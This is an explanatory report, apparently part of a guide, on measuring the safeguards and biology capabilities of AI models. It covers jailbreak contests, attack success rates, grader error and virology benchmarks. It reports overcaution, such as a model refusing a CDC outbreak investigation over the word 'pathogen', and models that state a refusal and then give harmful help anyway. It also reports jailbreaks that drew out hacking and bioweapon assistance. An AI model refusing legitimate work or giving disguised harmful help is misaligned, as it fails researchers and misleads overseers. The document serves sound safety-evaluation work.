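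After the developer repairs a fault, the testers need to try more than the original attack. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing against GPT-6 Astra and found no material loss of protection. Systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits on its hacking benchmark. When OpenAI searched for new kinds of attack, however, it found more jailbreaks that drew out help with hacking, and it had to make further repairs. A retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop any attack by making the model refuse nearly everything.

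### SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio (2026) tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. Three of its biologists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking with the models to assess how willing they were to answer high-risk questions and how much they knew. OpenAI had switched off the separate biological filters but left the models' trained refusals in place. SecureBio also ran fixed tests of knowledge and of multi-step computer tasks.

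The models usually recognised dangerous requests and gave brief, general advice instead of practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a beginner got, but that an experienced attacker might still get research direction and guidance on design software. The biologists managed to weaken some refusals but did not test jailbreaks systematically, so they did not establish whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

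Some refusals were also less complete than they looked. In one task on planning protein design, the later version stated a refusal in every run, but many of its answers still met a good part of the scoring criteria because it then offered an "alternative". A grader who stopped reading at the refusal would have scored these runs as safe. SecureBio saw similar behaviour in other tasks and in the biologists' own conversations.

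The later version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. No human expert who took the test scored as high, though experts often answer only part of such a test. The biologists' own checks were more revealing. One biologist described the samples and aim of a study with unpublished results, and the experiments the model proposed largely matched those the scientists had run. Unpublished studies make good tests because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In another conversation, the model misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until the biologist pointed it out.

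The choice of safeguards limited what SecureBio could learn. Two of the virologists had trouble assessing the models' knowledge of their specialties because of the models' refusals. The refusals also did not show how the finished product would behave, because the filters were off. Twenty-two hours is enough to discover important patterns, but it covers only a small part of what three experts could have asked.

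The assessment also shows the value of a tester publishing its own account. In its model report, OpenAI wrote that the tested versions had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model. SecureBio, in its own report, described their behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, but someone who read only OpenAI's would get a more favourable impression.

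OpenAI gave SecureBio better access for the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a likely launch version and a "railfree" version without filters or trained refusals. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would pass the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The launch version refused outright, but the railfree version found a known method in the large majority of attempts and set a new record for the test. SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. Testing only the launch version would not have revealed this ability.

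SecureBio's experts also used the railfree version for their conversations. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a person still had to supply judgement. After the model's limited release on 26 June, SecureBio separately tested the safeguards with a fixed set of prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI reported that when SecureBio ran the same test on GPT-6 Astra, it refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The stronger safeguards therefore made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary biologists.

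### Contests, bounties and time to failure

In a contest or bounty, the organiser sets a target and a prize, and outsiders decide how to attack. The target is usually a universal jailbreak that gets answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. This attracts people the developer would never have thought to hire and gives them a reason to report what they find. If the organiser also records the hours participants spend, they can see how much effort an attack takes.

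*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two such contests, which Anthropic ran on filters it had trained with written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

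Nobody broke the first system and somebody broke the second, but the comparison is not very informative because the second group was larger and faced a system that refused less. Even so, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of attack suggests that finding one was hard for most people.

OpenAI has published clear targets for its biology bounties but much less information about effort. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, plus $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several jailbreaks. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and covered only the model's desktop coding application. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned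 this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. Accepted applicants sign a confidentiality agreement.

The announcements do not give the number of participants, their hours or the outcome. Without the hours, a reader could not tell whether an unclaimed prize meant that hundreds of skilled people had failed or that 12 people had tried for a weekend. Offering the large prize only to the first winner may also discourage people who expect someone else to win first.

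A developer learns more from how many hours it takes to break a model than from whether the model passes or fails. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. If every model can fail eventually, a pass may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. Suppose a team of experts breaks one model in 40 minutes and another after 300 hours. A pass-or-fail test would record both as failures, but the second attack takes weeks, which gives the developer many more chances to notice suspicious messages and ban the account.

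Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. This speed is worrying, although the testers had extensive inside information and an outsider would probably need longer. The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological requests could also be quite different.

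Time to failure is an imperfect measure because it depends on the testers' skill and on what they already know from earlier models. It also measures only how long it takes to discover an attack. Once someone shares a jailbreak, everybody else can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. A short time to failure is therefore strong evidence of weak safeguards, but a long one is reassuring only if the developer can also respond quickly.

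### People and automated attackers

Automated testing can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In the first internal campaign, the best attack succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after repairs it succeeded on none. A program can also replay every known attack whenever the developer changes the model, which would be tedious for a human expert. Many researchers use automation. Of the 104 papers in Feffer and colleagues' survey, 42 combined large numbers of test prompts with AI help, and 20 relied on people alone.

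Outside testers were still necessary despite the huge search, since the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks, while four private firms using both human and automated methods found none that met the criteria for a serious one. These results don't show that automated searches are now better than people at finding jailbreaks, because the firms had to meet a demanding standard and OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked.

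Automated search works best where a program can check for success, as in hacking, where it can test whether an exploit worked. In biology, an automated attacker has to rely on a grader's rating of the text, so it may become very good at producing answers that look dangerous to the grader, whether or not they are correct. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they can notice when an impressive answer is wrong or when a dull one contains the advice an attacker needs.

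When testing for catastrophic misuse, a developer with a limited budget should probably use programs for breadth and repetition, and reserve experts for open-ended exploration and for checking the most worrying answers. A developer that can afford only one should choose experts while the threat is still poorly understood. Once the experts have described the failures they care about, programs can search for similar ones.

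### An invented campaign plan

The plan below is invented, including all its numbers. It is for a company preparing to release a chatbot with web search.

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A biology graduate working alone wants help growing a known pathogen. |
| Scope | The public chat product, in English and Spanish. Specialists write 12 dangerous requests and 12 harmless ones on related subjects. |
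| Testers | Four pairs, each with one biologist and one experienced jailbreaker. |
| Version | The company freezes a release candidate for each round. |
| Access | In round one, each pair works for 20 hours with an ordinary customer's access, then 20 hours with information about which safeguard blocked each message. |
| Safeguards | On for all pairs. One further biologist spends 20 hours with a version that does not refuse, to check whether it knows enough to be dangerous. |
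| Positive control | Each pair first spends two and a half hours on an older model with a known weakness. If no pair finds the weakness, the company changes the team or the method. |
| Instructions | Two-thirds of the time on the 12 dangerous requests, one-third on free exploration. |
| Log | The system records every message, the version and the time. Testers note why they abandoned an approach. |
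| Grading | Two outside biologists grade each suspect answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. An answer counts if it is correct and would help the imagined attacker. |
| Failure | One jailbreak gets answers that count for at least eight of the 12 dangerous requests. |
| Stopping rule | Each pair works its full hours, even after a failure. Testing pauses if an answer seems too dangerous to keep in the ordinary log. |
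| Repair and retest | The company has two weeks for repairs. It replays each successful attack with 20 variations and repeats the harmless requests. Each pair then gets 20 new hours with an ordinary customer's access. |
| Cost | 580 hours of expert time, including 60 for grading, at $200 an hour: $116,000. |

Suppose that in round one, three of the four pairs find their first universal jailbreaks after six, 22 and 31 hours, and the fourth finds none in 40. After the repairs, one pair succeeds after 15 hours and the other three find nothing in 20. These results don't show that the repairs helped. The number of successful pairs fell from three to one, but the second round was half as long, and only one pair had succeeded by the 20-hour mark in either round. The repairs may still have helped, since the pairs had more practice by the second round. To compare the full rounds, the company would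 need to give the pairs another 20 hours with inside information, as in round one.

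## Fixed prompt sets and attack success rates

The company in the invented plan could not tell whether its repairs had helped, because its testers had less time and more practice in the second round. A fixed prompt set avoids this problem by keeping the requests, settings and grading rule the same in each round. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals with at least one success under the test's rules. Those rules vary so much that 40% in one test may mean something quite different from 40% in another.

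### Building and running a set

By early 2024 researchers had published many automated attacks on language models, but they rarely tested them on the same requests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different testing set-ups and built a common one to replace them. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary to guide them in writing 510 harmful requests by hand. They wrote many of these to ask for more than a search engine could provide. For example, asking how to make cocaine would not qualify, because the chemistry is in published papers, but asking which of several published methods would be easiest to carry out at home undetected would. They reserved 410 requests for the final test and forbade tuning attacks or defences on them.

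The researchers also set each model to always choose its most likely next word, so the same prompt always produced the same reply. This makes a test repeatable but unlike ordinary use. They capped replies at 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) after finding that length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Many older graders searched for refusal phrases, and a longer reply gives them more text in which to find one.

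Mazeika and colleagues first tested graders on three difficult kinds of reply: a refusal followed by the harmful content anyway, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text that answered a different request. Many graders from earlier papers did badly. The researchers then compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence was always effective.

HarmBench became a template for later prompt sets, but its overall score is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse. Only one of its seven subject categories covers chemical and biological weapons, and that category also includes illegal drugs. Of the 510 requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, so a developer could improve the score noticeably by stopping its model from reproducing such text.

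Newer prompt sets are narrower. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) used 200 prompts of its own, 50 for each of four kinds of weapon. It also divided them equally among four kinds of help, such as retrieving knowledge or giving instructions for a process. Equal numbers ensure that the set neglects no kind of weapon, but the overall attack success rate depends on the mix. A model that failed on every nuclear prompt and no others would have a rate of 25% on this set, but 5% on a set in which one prompt in 20 was nuclear. The rates for each kind of weapon are therefore more useful than the overall rate.

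In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that half of the requests state a harmful purpose openly, while the rest state no purpose but are dangerous because of the technical information they seek. A request qualified for the second half only if rewording could not make it innocent. "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd at a public event" did not qualify, because without the last few words it is an ordinary question about buying a gun.

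To write the technical half, the team described 30 narrow subjects and had a jailbroken open-weight model propose 15 requests on each. Three other models rated the proposals, and staff chose six per subject. Two outside experts then judged whether each request made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could disguise it as legitimate. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where attackers and industry use many of the same materials. The team did not seek expert review of the openly harmful half.

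For every request, the team also collected ten answers from the jailbroken model and turned their harmful content into a checklist. A grading model scored each new reply on compliance, relevance and how much of the checklist it contained, and a reply had to pass all three to count as a success. Because the checklist came from the jailbroken model's answers, a reply that repeated that model's mistakes could still pass. The success rate therefore measures how often a model gave detailed help, whether or not the help was correct.

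FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five subjects. Of 1,000 jailbreaks that the team assembled at random from known components, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 more by hand, and the counts rose to 385 and 231. Neither batch contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

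The share of jailbreaks that were universal against Grok 4.5 went from 6% to 77% while the model, the requests and the grader stayed the same. Both percentages depend on who chose the attacks as well as on the model. The ranking of the models is more reliable than either percentage because it was the same in both batches.

### How the counting rule changes the number

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

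Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival attack on the same model. Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies per request for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings. A program chose the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if a grader judged that reply harmful. The rival attack got one reply per request.

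Extra attempts make an enormous difference. Suppose that a single attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of failing 392 times in a row is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

The 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single reply is. With 392 tries, a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 would almost certainly count as a success, even though nobody had improved the attack or weakened the model. Huang and colleagues' attack may still be the better one, but we can't tell from these two numbers. A fairer comparison would give the rival attack 392 tries too.

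Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% for most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made the model's output more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one for some others. Over 49 replies, a small chance of success on each reply adds up to a large chance that at least one succeeds.

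Suppose one model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of answering each request on any attempt. Both have a single-reply rate of 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model has still answered only 20% of them, while the second has answered almost all of them at least once. A tester would have to report both rates to show that the models are alike on single attempts but differ on repeated ones.

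Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model in a study that also allowed about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. Anyone who reports a new attack's best-of-50 rate should therefore also report the rate for plain requests sent 50 times each.

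The appropriate counting rule depends on the threat model. If a developer bans accounts after a few suspicious messages, the rate after three or four attempts may be the most realistic. With a downloaded model, an attacker can try thousands of times. In the test, the grader picks out the one good answer among hundreds, but a real attacker would have to recognise it themselves. An expert might manage that, but a beginner would probably struggle, so a best-of-392 rate exaggerates what a beginner could get. The safest practice is to report both the single-attempt rate and the rate after a stated number of attempts.

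### How grader errors change the number

Graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss some real successes, and they count some harmless replies as successes. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of other replies that it wrongly counts. If each request gets one reply, real successes contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate and false alarms contribute FPR × (1 − *a*), so on average:

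measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader labels 80% of each system's replies correctly.

| Per 100 replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the grader catches | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
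| Other replies it wrongly counts | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Replies it grades correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the grader makes different mistakes on its replies. This could happen if B tends to discuss a dangerous subject at length without giving usable help. Using the same grader for both systems does not prevent the problem, and neither does reporting the grader's 80% accuracy.

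Published results contain similar distortions. Using a rule-based grader, one team measured its attack's success rate as 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a grader based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed the models' safety ranking. The team also found that both graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful help, but rarely made this error with other models.

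FAR.AI checked its grader more carefully than most. Its red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand, and two people independently labelled a fifth of them, with good agreement. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, which makes its TPR 0.764. If the true rate were 50%, the grader would on average report

0.764 × 0.5 + 0.023 × 0.5 ≈ 39%.

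This grader therefore understates the problem for a vulnerable model and overstates it for a very safe one. A model with a true rate of 1% would get a measured rate of about 3%, and three-quarters of the counted successes would be false positives. In chemistry, where Timm and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 7.6%, a model that never helped an attacker would still get a measured rate of nearly 8%. When the measured rate is this low, someone should read every reply that the grader counted as a success.

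FAR.AI also used the labels to compare the grader's errors across models. The grader missed 24.7% of the successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those against Grok 4.3, a difference too small to distort a comparison between the two models much. However, the red-teamers were not weapons specialists, so they could judge whether a reply was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct.

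### Mislabelled requests and refused questions

A prompt set can also contain requests that no model needs to refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested answered 31% to 52% of them. These rates are less alarming given that the requests include asking for tips on dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

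Before a test, the organisers can send every request without a jailbreak and read the ones that models readily answer. Some will reveal a real weakness, but others will turn out to be harmless. FAR.AI ran this check and found that every model refused almost all of its chemistry and explosives requests, which reassured the team after its experts had disagreed about some of them. The check is poor at confirming that a request is dangerous, since a model's refusal doesn't prove it.

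Models also refuse legitimate questions, a fault known as over-refusal. In 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to use Claude while tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, but the model refused questions that contained the word "pathogen", according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). A test that counts only harmful answers would give this behaviour a perfect score. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that its models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

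Harmless controls work in fixed sets as they do in informal tests. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a set on national security and public safety, each control shares keywords or a topic with a dangerous request but differs in intent. The shared keywords matter because a filter that blocks the word "pathogen" would pass a test whose harmless questions were all about cooking. Each dangerous request comes with one to seven yes-or-no questions for the grader. The Korean version replaces some American details with local equivalents, such as a South Korean weapons test site in place of an American one.

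Small changes in over-refusal can affect many people. GPT-6 Astra refused about 17 percentage points more of SecureBio's high-risk requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If a service received 10,000 harmless biology questions for every ten dangerous ones, Astra would, at those rates, refuse about two more dangerous requests and 370 more harmless ones than Sol. Real questions are probably easier to classify than SecureBio's, so the actual increase in refused harmless questions may be much smaller. The extra refusals may well be worthwhile if one of the two dangerous requests could help cause an epidemic, but a developer can judge this only if the test reports both refusal rates.

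### Cisco's 88%

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cited attack success rates as high as 88% in its headline. The article combined two pieces of work by the technology company Cisco. In one, which The Wall Street Journal had reported, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five conversational turns. The 88% comes from the other, a report Cisco had published in May on many kinds of harmful content.

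*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 models from five companies. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, and attack success rates ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for Amazon's Nova Micro. Cisco also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Those success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Only the single prompts are strictly a fixed set, because adaptive conversations differ from model to model.

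The conversations covered subjects as varied as murder, forest exploitation and branded content, and Conley and Chang give no separate success rate for biological weapons. None of the three chatbots in the biological test had the highest or lowest success rate in the range. That test shows that such attacks can succeed, but The Next Web does not report how many attempts Cisco made, which questions it asked or how it graded the answers.

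Cisco selected its prompts partly because they tended to succeed, so the 88.30% figure does not estimate how often harmful requests succeed in general. The success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast fell to 43.47% with reasoning mode on. Cisco also tested the models without the standing instructions and filters that a finished product might add, so customers may see different results.

Cisco measures the share of attacks that succeed, and each conversation contained about five attacks on average. If those attacks were independent, a rate of 12% per attack would mean that roughly 46% of conversations contained at least one success. They are probably not independent, so the real share would be lower. Even so, Cisco's rates are not comparable with those from a test that counts each conversation once.

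The grader is the least certain part of the measurement. Conley and Chang used the success labels from Cisco's data without regrading the replies, and they treat the reliability of those labels as outside the scope of their report. Without the grader's true positive and false positive rates for each model, nobody can correct the attack success rates for grader error.

Even so, the widest gaps in the ranking are probably real. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro, at 73.35%, are far above the six models between 11% and 14%. Grader error alone could produce such a gap only if the grader were nearly useless on some of the models. The order within the group of six is much less certain, and Conley and Chang warn that rankings could shift if they repeated the tests. Breakdowns by subject are even less reliable, because Cisco usually made only five attacks per model on each subject,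 so one extra success raises the rate by 20 percentage points.

The most useful result is the difference between single prompts and conversations. Single-prompt attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, about 34%, against Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A company that compared the two using only single prompts would have considered them equally safe.

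### Tracking changes over time

Fixed prompt sets are most reliable when a tester compares versions of the same model and changes nothing else. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart, with the same requests and reasoning level. Of the jailbreaks the experienced red-teamer had assembled, ten were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. An overall score could have hidden the improvement in biology, and a few improvised questions would probably have missed it.

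The grader missed 33% of the successes in biology, which makes even this result less certain. If those misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten jailbreaks passed that threshold on Grok 4.3, so the misses were not evenly spread. FAR.AI's hand-labelled replies included some from Grok 4.3 but none from Grok 4.5, so part of the drop could be due to the grader missing more successes because the newer model words its answers differently. Labelling about 50 of Grok 4.5's biology replies by hand would help test this.

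Developers use fixed sets for the same purpose. Amazon had experts write safe and dangerous questions about particular chemicals, with accurate answers for the safe ones and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the new model handled the dangerous questions more safely than the earlier Nova Premier.

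A fixed prompt set becomes less informative as developers become familiar with it. HarmBench prohibits tuning on its test requests, but outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data to check. A tester can keep half of the requests secret and compare a model's results on the two halves. If a new model improves on the published half but not on the secret one, its developer has probably trained it on the published requests or on something very similar.

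Graders also need replacing from time to time, especially when the grader is a commercial model that its developer may withdraw. The tester should keep the old replies and rescore them with the new grader. Otherwise, a fall in the attack success rate from 12% to 8% might reflect only the change of grader.

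## Measuring what a model can do when it does not refuse

A model that refuses every request in a fixed prompt set may still be able to help, because developers train refusal on top of knowledge the model already has. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average. But Beam has open weights, so anyone with the skill and equipment can retrain it to stop refusing and then get whatever help it can give. A new jailbreak could have much the same effect on a closed model.

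Developers therefore also run capability evaluations, but refusals can badly distort the results. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 out of 60. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 90%, or 54 out of 60. The difference implies that Astra avoided 16 questions. Leaving those out would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%. The threshold, based on experts' most common answers, was 80%, so Astra looks worse than the experts if avoided questions count as wrong, and better if they count as correct or are left out.

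Each way of scoring refusals has a weakness. Counting them as wrong hides what a model knows, while counting them as correct makes a model look more capable whenever its developer trains it to refuse more. Astra's adjusted scores rose sharply on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the rise to refusals. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* also says the few large jumps are probably artefacts of the adjustment. Excluding refused questions can also mislead, because the remaining ones may be easier. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in a test on high-concern pathogens, so its high score on the rest is hard to interpret.

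It is usually better to test a version without trained refusals, which developers call "helpful-only". OpenAI did this for its hardest biology tests. The helpful-only version of Astra did worse than the version with refusals at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better at predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter (0.45 against 0.42). Removing refusals can evidently change a model's performance as well as its willingness to answer, so testers should run both versions and take the higher score seriously.

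### From a threat model to a score

OpenAI based its TroubleshootingBench test on a threat model in which a novice tries to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that the novice would struggle most with laboratory work, especially with finding out why an experiment has failed. Textbooks seldom cover this kind of troubleshooting, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and rarely write down.

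Evaluators then write questions that represent the chosen step. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had personally used, none of which is available online. For each of the 52 procedures, they invented three mistakes and described the failed results, which gave 156 questions. The model has to identify the mistake and correct it.

Testers then have to elicit the model's best performance by adjusting its instructions, tools and reasoning time. If they adjust these on the same questions they use for the final score, the instructions may suit only those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets of questions. Testers explore with two to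 five questions, refine their settings on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb and suit small tests poorly. With 60 questions, the final set would have only 12 to 18, so one answer would move the score by about six to eight percentage points. Testers with so few questions would do better to refine their settings on similar questions from elsewhere.

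A program can grade multiple-choice answers exactly, but written answers usually need a grading model. Experts take the same test for comparison. Twelve experts took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%.

Developers should fix the threshold before they see the model's score, or they may be tempted to choose one that gives a convenient answer. They should also decide what the score could establish. A low enough score might rule out a dangerous ability and a high one might rule it in, but a score in between should leave the matter open. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to state these conditions in their model reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined detailed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind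 and found that none specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. The test also excludes general biology methods and any material SecureBio considered too hazardous.

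A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In SecureBio's preferred format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. This is much harder than picking one answer from a list. If someone judged each statement correctly 75% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get a five-statement question entirely right only 24% of the time (0.75^5 ≈ 0.24).

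SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions matched to their specialties, and they averaged only 22.1%, partly because of the scoring rule. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. It also beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that person had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already overtaken the median expert in February 2024.

The correct answers represent a consensus among several experts, so these results don't mean that o3 was a better virologist than 94% of virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. An individual virologist may know one laboratory's methods very well and still disagree with the consensus. For a novice with a failed experiment, however, a reliable source of consensus advice could be more useful than one expert's opinion.

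The format also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's original report on o3 used an easier version with a single correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it. As Reed and colleagues point out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on SecureBio's harder format. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the models had stopped getting better at helping with virology.

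### Current scores and saturated tests

The highest score SecureBio has measured on the test so far is 57.8%, for GPT-6 Astra, with refused questions left out. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% five months earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's coding software. OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra in its own run. The table shows that result alongside those from the other three tests OpenAI used to judge whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

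| Test | Threshold from experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions on errors in published procedures) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 multiple-choice questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

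With the refusal adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as able to help novices, but says results from laboratory trials could change its view.

A test is saturated when it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Biology tests saturate quickly. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark and most parts of LAB-Bench, a set of research tasks, were largely saturated by June 2025. OpenAI now thinks its tacit knowledge test could be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both.

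Models have also gotten perfect scores on some computer-based laboratory tasks. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every attempt at designing DNA fragments that fit together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same when writing code for a laboratory robot.

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test keep rising, so it still distinguishes between models, but it can no longer show that a leading model is worse than the experts. Nobody knows how much higher scores can go, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and some of those official answers may be wrong.

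OpenAI has turned to unpublished experimental results for harder tests. These tests concern a higher level of danger, at which a model could help an expert develop a new threat or complete the whole process without human help. In one test, the model studies 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, with measurements of how well each one packages genetic material, and then predicts the results for 1,100 others. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and around 0 if it guesses. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, both below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. A simple method based on a protein model scored 0.288.

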